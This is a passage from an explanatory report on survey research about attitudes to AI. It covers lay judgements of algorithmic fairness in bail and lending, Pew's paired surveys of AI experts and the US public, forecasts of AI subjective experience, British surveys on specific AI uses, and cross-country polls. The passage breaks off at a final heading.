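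*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) got a different result by showing people the rates in bar charts. Each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers compared two programs for deciding bail. For example, the first might wrongly deny bail to 35% of both black and white defendants but be 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other. The second would then be 61% accurate for both groups but wrongly deny bail to 45% of one and 24% of the other.

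In that comparison, 54% to 57% of workers preferred equal false positive rates, depending on which race did worse, and 15% to 18% preferred equal accuracy. Harrison and colleagues also compared equal false positive rates with equal chances of bail, the equal selection rate that Srivastava's workers had favoured. When white defendants did worse, 47% chose equal false positive rates and 16% chose equal chances of bail, but neither option had a clear lead when black defendants did worse.

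Both teams recruited Americans from Mechanical Turk and asked about criminal justice, so the samples probably don't explain the disagreement. Harrison and colleagues suspect that it arose from how each study displayed the algorithms. The teams also asked different questions. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues asked which one people would rather see used. Many people treat these as separate questions. One participant in Harrison's study thought that wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races was unbiased, but that the error rate was still too high to be entirely fair.

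Harrison's study had twelve versions, covering six trade-offs and two possible disadvantaged groups. In nine of them, neither side had a statistically significant lead, and at least 24% of workers preferred each side. With about 40 people per version, the study could have missed moderate preferences, but it would probably have detected a preference close to the 80% in Srivastava's crime scenario.

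A lender can split money between applicants, a compromise that bail decisions do not allow. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate the fairness of three ways to allocate $50,000 between two loan applicants who had each requested the full amount: splitting it equally, giving it all to the applicant with the better repayment rate, or dividing it in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split would be about $31,800 and $18,200.

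The first experiment, with 200 workers, gave no information about race. Workers rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one at every pair of repayment rates. They also preferred it to giving one applicant everything, except when the rates were very far apart. In the second experiment, with 1,800 workers, one applicant was black and the other white. Workers again rated the proportional split fairest overall. When the rates were far apart, they thought it fairer to give everything to the better applicant than to split it equally, but only if the better applicant was black.

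Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action. The result also means none of the definitions they tested fully captures people's views, since all of them treat race as irrelevant once the repayment rates are known. The popularity of the proportional split is harder to interpret, because that option always fell between the other two and may have appealed to people who just wanted a compromise.

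### What changes people's judgements

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies of how people judge decisions by algorithms. Eleven were about criminal justice and seven about work, especially hiring. The published version (2022) covers 58 studies, and the evidence still comes almost entirely from Western democracies.

People tend to think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour. The 2021 review found this in two studies, though in one it applied only to less educated respondents. Another study found that people thought an algorithm was less fair the further its decision was from what they had predicted. Participants in the experiments on formal measures had nothing to gain or lose, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently if an algorithm were judging them.

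*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) reports experiments in which a model judged the participants. In one part of its second study, people's ratings of the model's fairness did not reliably depend on whether it treated groups equally, or even on whether it was biased against their own group. There may still be an effect too small for the study to detect. People who receive decisions one at a time have little chance of noticing a group's error rate, so a model could satisfy a formal measure of fairness without seeming any fairer to them.

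Explanations have mixed effects on how fair people think an algorithm is. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which an explanation made an algorithm seem less fair when it revealed an uneven division and fairer when it revealed an equal one. That is encouraging, because a good explanation ought to make an unfair system look worse. However, *Explaining Models* (2019) found that people's judgements after reading an explanation also depended partly on how far they already trusted machine learning and what they thought of using a particular input. Experiments on transparency in general also conflict, with one finding that it made an algorithm seem fairer and another finding no effect.

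Whether people want a human involved depends heavily on the decision. In eight of Harrison's twelve versions, 58% to 81% of workers preferred a human judge to either program, mostly saying that a judge could consider each case individually. Workers did not clearly prefer a program in any version. Even when 81% of workers called one program mostly or completely fair, only 44% wanted a program instead of a judge.

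Studies of hiring have also found that people think human decisions are fairer. In one, adding human oversight made an algorithm seem fairer, but not as fair as a person deciding alone. But when Natali Helberger and colleagues asked survey respondents in general terms whether a human or a computer would make the fairer decision, 54% chose the computer and 33% the human. Participants in a study of university admissions also judged the algorithm fairer. People seem to trust computers to be consistent but doubt that they can consider unusual circumstances.

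Research on combining people and algorithms is just as divided. Rosanna Nagtegaal found that people thought a combination fairest for complex decisions, while another experiment found that the amount of human involvement made no difference. This is partly because "a human in the loop" can mean anything from a clerk who approves every recommendation to a judge who treats the score as one piece of evidence. More recently, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies how different set-ups of human decision-makers affect the people subject to their decisions.

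Political differences are more consistent, at least in the United States. In two studies by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, conservatives were more willing than liberals to let an algorithm use sensitive information such as race or gender. Harrison and colleagues found that Republicans rated the bail programs somewhat fairer than Democrats did. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) confirmed that political views affect which information people consider fair to use in bail decisions, and found that personal experience with such decisions does too.

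People's own group can also affect which algorithms they judge fair. In an American experiment on policing, black respondents thought automated decisions fairer than human ones, but only when they felt black people were poorly represented among the human decision-makers. Two other studies found that women objected more strongly than men to the use of gender as an input. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences by race, gender or politics, but conservatives made up only 19% of their participants, so they could have detected only large political differences.

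### Whether developers should follow these preferences

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the right measure of fairness for a system is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in that setting, because algorithms affect people's lives. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Majority support for equal selection rates in a survey, for example, does not by itself show that a court should adopt them.

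Developers willing to defer to the public still could not determine from these experiments which measure to choose. Srivastava's participants favoured equal selection rates, Harrison's leaned towards equal false positive rates, and Saxena's preferred a proportional split, which is not a comparison between groups. People may also accept an input they would otherwise reject if a survey mentions a benefit. Harrison and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a fifth of respondents thought it fair to use race to predict reoffending, but 42% did if it made the predictions more accurate. In another experiment in Starke's review, support for using race and gender rose substantially once respondents learned that this could lead to better outcomes for minorities.

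Some respondents also don't understand the measures. According to Starke and colleagues, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) found that people who understood a definition of fairness were more likely to reject it. If so, some support for a formal measure may come from people who would oppose it if they understood it better.

Error rates are especially easy to misread. In the worked example above, the program is equally reliable for both groups, but someone who saw only the false positive rates of 43% and 19% could conclude that it applied a harsher standard to the first group. A group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on how the program treats its members, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality. Respondents can't tell these two causes apart if a survey leaves out base rates. *Measuring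 Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) studies how infra-marginality affects lay judgements.

The formal measures may also leave out much of what people care about. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one of their measures represented human judgement well. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* instead asked people to explain their ratings of AI decisions in their own words. Their reasons concerned the role of humans, the data, the effects of AI on society and the properties of the algorithms, and comparing error rates between groups covers only a small part of these.

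Few of the people in these samples belong to the groups most at risk from unfair decisions. About 10% of Harrison's 502 participants were black, or roughly four in each version of the experiment. Harrison and colleagues say they had too few non-white participants to test whether people's own race affected their reaction to a program that disadvantaged one group. They also suggest repeating the study with people who have first-hand experience of the criminal justice system. Defendants are a small part of the population, so even a sample matched to the census would include few of them. Because personal experience of bail affects people's views, a general sample can't represent the views of defendants.

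Defenders of this research can reply that courts and governments need people to accept their decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler has found that people who think legal procedures are fair are more likely to see the authorities as legitimate and obey the law. In a survey about university admissions described by Starke and colleagues, students who thought an algorithm was unfair were more inclined to protest against it. Job applicants who felt an algorithm had treated them unfairly were more likely to consider suing. The studies of algorithms measure what people say they would do, but an institution that ignored their findings would be taking a risk.

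Legitimacy is a good reason for developers to find out what people object to, but not to adopt whichever fairness measure is most popular in a survey. A system can seem fair because nobody has noticed its errors, or because it favours the people surveyed. Surveys are more useful as evidence of particular objections. If 71% of respondents think it unfair to use a defendant's education and behaviour at school, a court should at least have to show that this information improves predictions enough to justify using it.

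Harrison and colleagues warn against using surveys to choose the measure, since a choice backed by only a bare majority would leave many people unhappy. They want developers to disclose their trade-offs so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the system. They also think people should be able to reject every version, because over half of the participants who thought neither program was biased still preferred a human judge.

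## Paired surveys of AI experts and the public in the United States

In 2024, Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the American public the same questions at about the same time, as a fair comparison requires. It surveyed 5,410 American adults from its probability panel in August, and 1,013 AI experts, all authors or speakers at AI conferences, between mid-August and the end of October. It published the results in April 2025.

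Pew's first invitations to experts got very few replies, so it waited for the university term to begin, rewrote the email and offered a $25 gift card. Of the experts who answered, 74% were men, 50% were Asian and 86% had a postgraduate degree. Two thirds worked at universities and 21% at private companies. Forty percent were students.

### Where the two groups differ and agree

| Answer | Experts | Public | Difference (points) |
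|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% | +39 |
| AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% | −20 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | +36 |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | −36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% | −25 |
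| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 |
| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% | −20 |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% | +2 |
| More worried that government regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% | −2 |
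| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | −4 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% | −9 |

If the experts were a random sample, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.5 points (√(1.6² + 3.1²)). The differences in the first eight rows are far larger, and most of those in the last six are about that size or smaller.

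The 39-point gap in the first row stays about the same without the people who said they were not sure about AI's impact (16% of the public and 6% of experts). Among the rest, 20% of the public and 60% of experts were positive.

Experts and the public disagree most about AI's benefits. Pew asked how likely AI was to make humans more productive over the next 20 years, and 74% of experts but only 17% of the public said extremely or very likely. The gap was only 15 points on whether AI would cause major harm to humans (20% of experts and 35% of the public). Most experts (84%) expected AI to improve medical care, but they were more likely than the public to expect it to harm elections (61% compared with 50%).

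Experts and the public disagree less about AI's effect on jobs than their overall forecasts suggest. When Pew asked about ten occupations, 73% of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, and about 60% of each expected fewer journalists. Majorities of both groups expected fewer jobs in three of the occupations, and a majority of experts also expected losses in a fourth, truck driving (62%, compared with 33% of the public). Yet only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs in the country overall. Experts seem to think that new work will make up for the work AI takes over, which many of the public doubt.

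### Gender, ethnicity and employer

Men and women differed much more among experts than among the public. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women did. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to expect a personal benefit (81% against 64%). Half of male experts thought that AI designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of female experts.

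Since most of the experts were men, some of the gap between experts and the public is really a gap between men and women. The size of this effect follows from Pew's percentages. If m is the share of men among the experts, then:

63m + 36(1 − m) = 56

This gives m = 20/27, or 74%, which matches the share of men Pew reports. If half the experts had been women, the positive share would have been (63 + 36)/2, or about 50%. The gap would have been 32 or 33 points instead of 39, so gender composition explains roughly 6 or 7 points of it.

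This calculation uses rounded figures, and Pew did not publish the result. It leaves out the 5% of experts who gave another answer or none. It also assumes that the women who responded are typical of women in the field, and that women who would join a more balanced field would think like those already in it.

A similar calculation for ethnicity has to reweight the public, because Pew had too few black and Hispanic experts to report their views separately. In the public, 31% of Asian adults were positive, compared with 15% of white adults, 15% of black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults. If the public had the experts' ethnic make-up, about 24% would have been positive instead of 17%. That would account for another 7 points of the gap, though the Asian figure covers only English speakers and the two effects may overlap. Even if they didn't overlap, about 25 points would remain. Neither calculation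 corrects for education.

Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 55% of those at universities, so a survey of academics alone would have found almost the same gap between experts and the public. The two groups of experts differed more in their confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

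### The public since 2024

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came within eight months, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows concern rising from 38% in mid-December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. Pew had dropped its 2021 wording before the first of these surveys, so a change in the question can't explain the increase.

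The total has barely changed since, but two age groups have moved in opposite directions. McClain and Park point out that concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points since 2023 and now exceeds 50% for the first time. Their table also shows a fall of 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, which they do not discuss. Pew's margins of error for age groups are wide (±4.1 points for under-30s in the 2024 survey). But even if the margin were ±5 points in each survey, the margin for a change between two surveys would be about ±7, so chance is unlikely to explain either trend.

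Pew's survey of February 2026 asked about AI's impact on "society" instead of "the U.S.", so the results are not strictly comparable with those from 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% expected a positive impact over the next 20 years and 40% a negative one. On a more comparable question, the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026. Republicans were the more doubtful party in 2024, but Democrats were in 2026, after a change of president. Some of this distrust evidently concerns whoever is in office and has little to do with AI.

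Neither of Pew's 2026 reports mentions a newer survey of experts, so its latest expert figures seem to be from 2024. Comparing them with the public's 2026 answers would be unfair to both groups, because experts may also have changed their minds since 2024.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later study by other researchers, surveyed 272 specialists, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. It had no public sample, and 68% of the specialists were men.

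Loakman and Lin surveyed both the public and AI practitioners in 2025 for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). They recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people answer one another's surveys. They counted people as practitioners if they described themselves as AI academics or industry professionals and rated their own knowledge of AI at least 3 out of 5. Of the 212 members of the public, 83% had a negative view of AI's present impact on society, compared with 46% of the 76 practitioners. For AI's future impact, the figures were 77% and 51%.

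Pew's survey and Loakman and Lin's both found the public more negative than the experts, but they differ on how negative each group is. About half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expected AI to have a bad effect in future, compared with 15% of Pew's experts. Respondents to Loakman and Lin's newer survey were mostly European and all self-selected, so it is a poor guide to the overall level of pessimism in the United States or elsewhere, though it does show that pessimists who work on AI are not hard to find.

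### Forecasts of conscious AI

AI researchers and the public make nearly the same predictions about whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed both groups in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. By their definition, a system has subjective experience if it has a point of view of its own from which it perceives things or has feelings, such as pleasure and pain.

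The expert sample was drawn from a random selection of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received an email invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, which should have kept people with strong views on that topic from being heavily overrepresented. The public sample was 825 American adults from Prolific, an opt-in platform, matched to the population by sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

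Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several dates, and the rest gave a date for each of several probabilities. Everyone also estimated the chance that it would never happen. These are the median answers:

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI system had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
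| Chance that it will never happen | 10% | 25% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues combined each person's two kinds of answer into one distribution and found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts. However, the public gave a significantly higher chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

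The forecasts are unreliable, though. The typical member of the public put the chance at 60% by 2100 when asked for a probability, but at 90% by 2075 when asked for a date. People who had to name a year could not answer "never", which probably pushed their answers earlier. Most people have also thought very little about this question, and some of the agreement may come from both groups guessing.

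The groups disagreed more about what to do. Forty-one per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers split almost evenly (41% for, 40% against). Majorities of both the public (85%) and researchers (68%) wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now, but the statement didn't specify whether the safeguards should protect people or the AI.

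Pew found no such difference on regulation in general, and neither did an earlier comparison of American voters and AI experts described in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Both groups in that earlier study favoured regulating AI, although the public rated risks to society as a whole as more likely and more serious than the experts did. Researchers seem to resist mainly restrictions on particular lines of research.

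### Why experts are more optimistic

Experts may know more about what AI can do. In Pew's survey, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among people who had used one, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found it extremely or very helpful. Experts were also more likely to think AI already drove better than people who drive for a living (51% against 19%), which probably explains why they expected truck drivers to lose work.

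But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because male and female experts met the same criteria for expertise and were still 27 points apart. In Loakman and Lin's public sample, 30% (about 64 people) worked in technology outside AI, and their views did not differ significantly from everyone else's, though the survey could have missed a modest difference in such a small group. Jakesch and colleagues, in their comparison of values, likewise found that familiarity with machine learning did not make people put a system's performance ahead of fairness.

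Experts also have more to gain from AI, which provides them with jobs, research grants and sometimes shares in a company. Three quarters of them expected to benefit personally. The difference between company and university experts over whether to trust companies is consistent with people's interests affecting their judgement. Loakman and Lin's finding on copyright is too: 31% of practitioners, compared with 4% of the public, favoured allowing companies to train AI on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Practitioners need that data, while writers and illustrators may lose work to AI trained on it.

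Still, self-interest may explain less of the experts' optimism than it seems to. Someone who thinks AI will be good for the whole country will probably expect to share in the benefits, so the 76% may be a result of optimism rather than its cause. Experts also saw risks to their own line of work. Half of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for software engineers, almost the same as the public's 48%.

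Another possibility is that optimists choose to work on AI. A student who thinks AI will do more harm than good has a strong reason to study something else. Pew's figures by age fit this idea, since 57% of experts under 30 expected a positive impact, compared with 54% of those aged 45 or over. If working on AI gradually made people optimistic, the older experts should have been more positive. But age is only a rough guide to experience, and older experts who became disillusioned may have left the field. To settle the matter, researchers would have to survey students before they chose a subject and again several years later.

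Distrust of AI companies does not seem to be the main reason the public was more pessimistic than experts, since 55% of experts also had little or no confidence in the companies. University experts distrusted them about as much as the public did, but were more than three times as likely as the public to expect a good outcome.

Psychologists studied this kind of disagreement long before chatbots existed. In *Rating the Risks*, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked experts and lay people to rate the risk of various activities and technologies. For the 25 with estimates of annual deaths, the experts' ratings followed the number of deaths very closely, as if "risk" meant "annual deaths", while lay people's ratings followed it only moderately.

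Lay people considered more than the numbers, so they were not necessarily getting the numbers wrong. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes later work in which Slovic's team asked people about some 90 activities and technologies. Respondents dreaded nuclear power and saw it as involuntary, uncontrollable, poorly understood, unfairly distributed and potentially catastrophic. Few of these descriptions applied to cars, which kill far more people.

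Experts and the public have also ranked environmental risks differently. Ann Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* that in 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses, near the top of 31 environmental problems. Polls at the time found that the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and polluted water. Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* (1987) that even well-intended policies may fail unless regulators understand such reactions.

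AI has several of the features that made nuclear power frightening. Most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI is used in their lives (59% in 2024), and many expect others to receive the benefits. But the role of unfamiliarity in Slovic's account fits recent trends less well. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although Pew changed the question slightly, and concern did not fall. It rose most among adults under 30. Among specific worries, experts and the public also differed most over job loss, which is a familiar harm. If Slovic's account applies to AI, the lack of control and the unfair distribution of gains probably matter more than its unfamiliarity.

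Slovic could also check people's ratings against estimates of actual deaths. Surveys about AI lack such a check because AI's effects over the next 20 years aren't yet known. The experts' 56% is therefore a forecast and can't be treated as the correct answer.

### Whether the public is ignorant

Pew's results suggest that the public worries about AI partly because it doesn't understand the technology. In 2024 only 40% of adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, and the public was much more likely than experts to answer "not sure". Just 27% of adults thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, whereas 79% of experts thought Americans did. The experts were probably closer to the truth, since many everyday services use AI in the background, but neither figure measures actual use.

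Experts were about as worried as the public about bias, false information and weak regulation, so the public had evidently not imagined these problems. If ignorance caused most of the worry, experts should have been less worried.

Learning about AI has not reassured people so far. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024, while concern rose from 38% to 51%. This doesn't prove that information made people worried, because much of what they heard may have been alarming news. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but the youngest adults have become the most negative.

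The experts' knowledge also covers only part of what Pew asked about. Someone who has published a paper on machine learning understands how such systems work but may not be an authority on the labour market. The experts were divided on jobs, with 39% expecting fewer, 33% expecting little change and 19% expecting more. Economists would be a better group to ask, and a layperson who disagrees with the experts on this question isn't necessarily misinformed.

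The survey on subjective experience is the best evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the disagreement between the public and researchers. The two groups gave similar forecasts for AI systems with subjective experience, so the public was not alarmed by an event that researchers thought impossible. The public was somewhat more likely to think such systems would be dangerous (59% against 46%), but the gap was wider, at 24 points, on whether developers should ever choose to build them. People who share a forecast can still disagree about whether the outcome is worth the risk, and a better understanding of the technology would not resolve that.

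## Attitudes in Britain and across countries

In its main question, Pew asks people how they feel about AI in daily life as a whole. Two British research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, asked about particular uses instead in *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), because few people can say what "AI" covers. In earlier British surveys, only 10% of people in 2017 and 13% in 2022 said they could explain it fully. For the 2023 survey, 4,010 adults each read short descriptions of nine uses from a list of 17. They said how beneficial they thought each use was and, in a separate question, how much it concerned them.

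That survey ran in November and December 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after it began. The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), questioned 3,513 people in October and November 2024. It cut the list to eight uses, two of them new (large language models such as ChatGPT, and mental health chatbots), and asked everyone about all eight. Both waves used probability panels, and 62% of the panel members invited to the second took part.

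The second wave also oversampled people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and black and Asian people, inviting more of them than a random draw would have and correcting for this by weighting. The first wave had only 90 black respondents, for a margin of error of about ±10 points, and did not report ethnic differences. The second had 198, for a margin of about ±7. The researchers had wanted 380, but the panel had only 353 black members, all of whom they invited.

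### Benefit and concern side by side

| Use (2024) | Very or fairly beneficial | Very or fairly concerned | Must have said both (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 30% |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | 13% |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 47% | 59% | 6% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 20% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 0% |

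The last column is calculated from the other figures. For police facial recognition, 91% and 39% add up to 130%, so at least 30% of people thought it both beneficial and worrying. On Pew's question about concern and excitement, most of these people would fall under "equally both", along with people who have no strong feelings either way. Their answers would also average over uses of AI that people judge very differently.

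The researchers subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating to get a net benefit score between −3 and +3. Detecting cancer from a scan had the highest average (1.34), followed by police facial recognition (1.17). Driverless cars and mental health chatbots had the lowest averages, and the chatbots averaged −0.56. The score is useful for ranking uses, but it loses the separate levels of benefit and concern that the two questions were meant to capture. Someone who finds a use very beneficial and very worrying gets zero, as does someone who finds it neither. Even for cancer detection, 64% of people worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the technology.

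People seem to care more about what an AI system is for than how it works. In the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people choosing between two applications were swayed more by the application itself than by the risks or benefits attached to it. They were particularly positive about AI that identifies people in need of financial support. In the Ada Lovelace survey, concern outweighed perceived benefit for AI that decides who is eligible for welfare. Both systems could use much the same data, but the one that decides eligibility can turn people away.

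Only 18% of people had heard of AI in welfare assessment before the survey, so at least two thirds of those who said it concerned them must have been reacting mainly to the description they had just read.

### Income, ethnicity and politics

People on low incomes gave most uses a lower net benefit score than better-off people did, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity and digital skills. For example, 48% of people on low incomes thought robotic care assistants would be beneficial, compared with 55% of the public. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, analysed the same data and wrote that people on low incomes were more concerned about all eight uses. In the main report, however, language models concerned 42% of people on low incomes and 47% of the public.

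People with few digital skills were less likely than average both to see language models as beneficial (41% against 63%) and to be concerned about them (38% against 47%). They may have had less information on which to base an opinion.

Ethnic differences in attitudes depended on how AI was used. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public, and these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Face-analysis software has made more mistakes about darker-skinned people, so they have good reason to worry. AI in welfare decisions concerned 71% of black people, compared with 59% of the public. Yet 80% of both black and Asian people thought language models beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. A pollster who asked only about "AI" could have found almost no ethnic difference, or a difference in either direction, depending on which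 use respondents had in mind.

Sippy and colleagues also compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. The two groups gave cancer detection nearly the same score (1.3 and 1.4), but the left scored welfare assessment at −0.6 and the right at +0.2. People with authoritarian views were much keener on police facial recognition than people with libertarian views (1.6 against 0.7). Left and right supported regulation equally. In Britain at least, politics seems to affect people's views of particular uses of AI more than their support for regulation.

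### What changed between the two waves

Britons became more worried about AI between 2022 and 2024, while their views of its benefits stayed about the same. Concern about its use in welfare assessment rose the most, from 44% to 59%. Awareness of this use did not rise (19%, then 18%), so hearing about welfare systems in particular probably did not cause the increase. A general change in mood after ChatGPT's release would explain it better, and would fit the jump in American concern during 2023.

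Changes to the survey could also account for some of the rise. The second wave used another company's panel, added Northern Ireland and asked about fewer uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the comparison indicative rather than conclusive. It reports that concern rose about every use included in both waves. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, which ran the fieldwork, excludes driverless cars from this rise. Concern about them went from 72% to 75%.

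The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, a change about five times its margin of error before allowing for weighting. The question asked what would increase people's comfort, and respondents could tick several answers, so someone who wants strict laws but would still feel uneasy might not have ticked this one. NatCen nevertheless describes the result as 72% support for laws regulating AI. In a more direct question, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a harmful AI product.

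More recent figures suggest that British opinion has continued to grow more negative. In June 2026 the ONS, the official statistics agency, found that 36% of adults agreed that AI would benefit them and 27% disagreed, up from 20% who disagreed in August 2025.

### The most and least worried countries

In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% across the countries were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where roughly half of adults were more concerned than excited. "Equally" was the most common answer in 15 countries, and "more excited" was not the most common in any.

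The market research company Ipsos asks people whether products and services using AI make them excited and, in a separate question, whether they make them nervous. According to Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific region were excited, compared with 56% in Latin America, 39% in Europe and 29% in North America. Nervousness varied less, at 65% in North America and about half in each of the other regions. Much of the difference in optimism between countries therefore comes from differences in excitement rather than nervousness.

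Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that Britain was among the gloomier countries about AI, with 62% of people nervous and 29% excited. In Japan, more people were excited (47%) than anxious (31%), according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and people in emerging economies trusted them most. Only 30% of Australians thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

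People in rich English-speaking countries were pessimistic in all three surveys, even though the questions and samples differed. The evidence on Brazil is mixed. Pew found Brazilians among the most worried, while Ipsos found Latin Americans more excited than Europeans.

None of these questions measures how much AI concerns people relative to other issues. A poll by the research firm Public First comes closer. It asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third chose AI development, more than chose immigration or energy security (GZERO Media, 2026).

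### Why countries might differ

People often explain the pattern by income, arguing that AI threatens comfortable jobs in rich countries and offers poorer countries a chance to catch up. Japan is a clear exception, and so is Singapore, which Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) lists among the world's most optimistic countries. Within Britain, poorer people are more negative about AI than richer people, the reverse of the pattern between countries. National averages don't show how a person's own income affects their views, so if income does matter between countries, it is probably a proxy for something else.

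Economic growth is a more plausible explanation. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers the 2025 wave, excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook. But that outlook is an attitude, not a measure of growth, and people who are hopeful about the economy may be hopeful about most things. Japan, which has had decades of slow growth, again fits badly.

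Distrust of government could make people fear AI because they expect nobody to restrain it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Testing the explanation would require knowing whether people in less trusting countries are also more worried about AI. American trends are weak evidence against it, since confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell between 2024 and 2026 while concern barely changed.

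Evidence on whether familiarity improves attitudes to AI is mixed. In the second British wave, people who had heard of a use of AI tended to see more net benefit in it, except for police facial recognition and language models. In the first wave, people who knew about targeted advertising on social media viewed it more negatively. Familiarity seems to make people more favourable to a technology that serves them, but less favourable to one that serves somebody else. Chatbot use can't fully explain national differences, because these existed before ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that the balance of those four reactions already differed between countries.

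### How far the comparisons can be trusted

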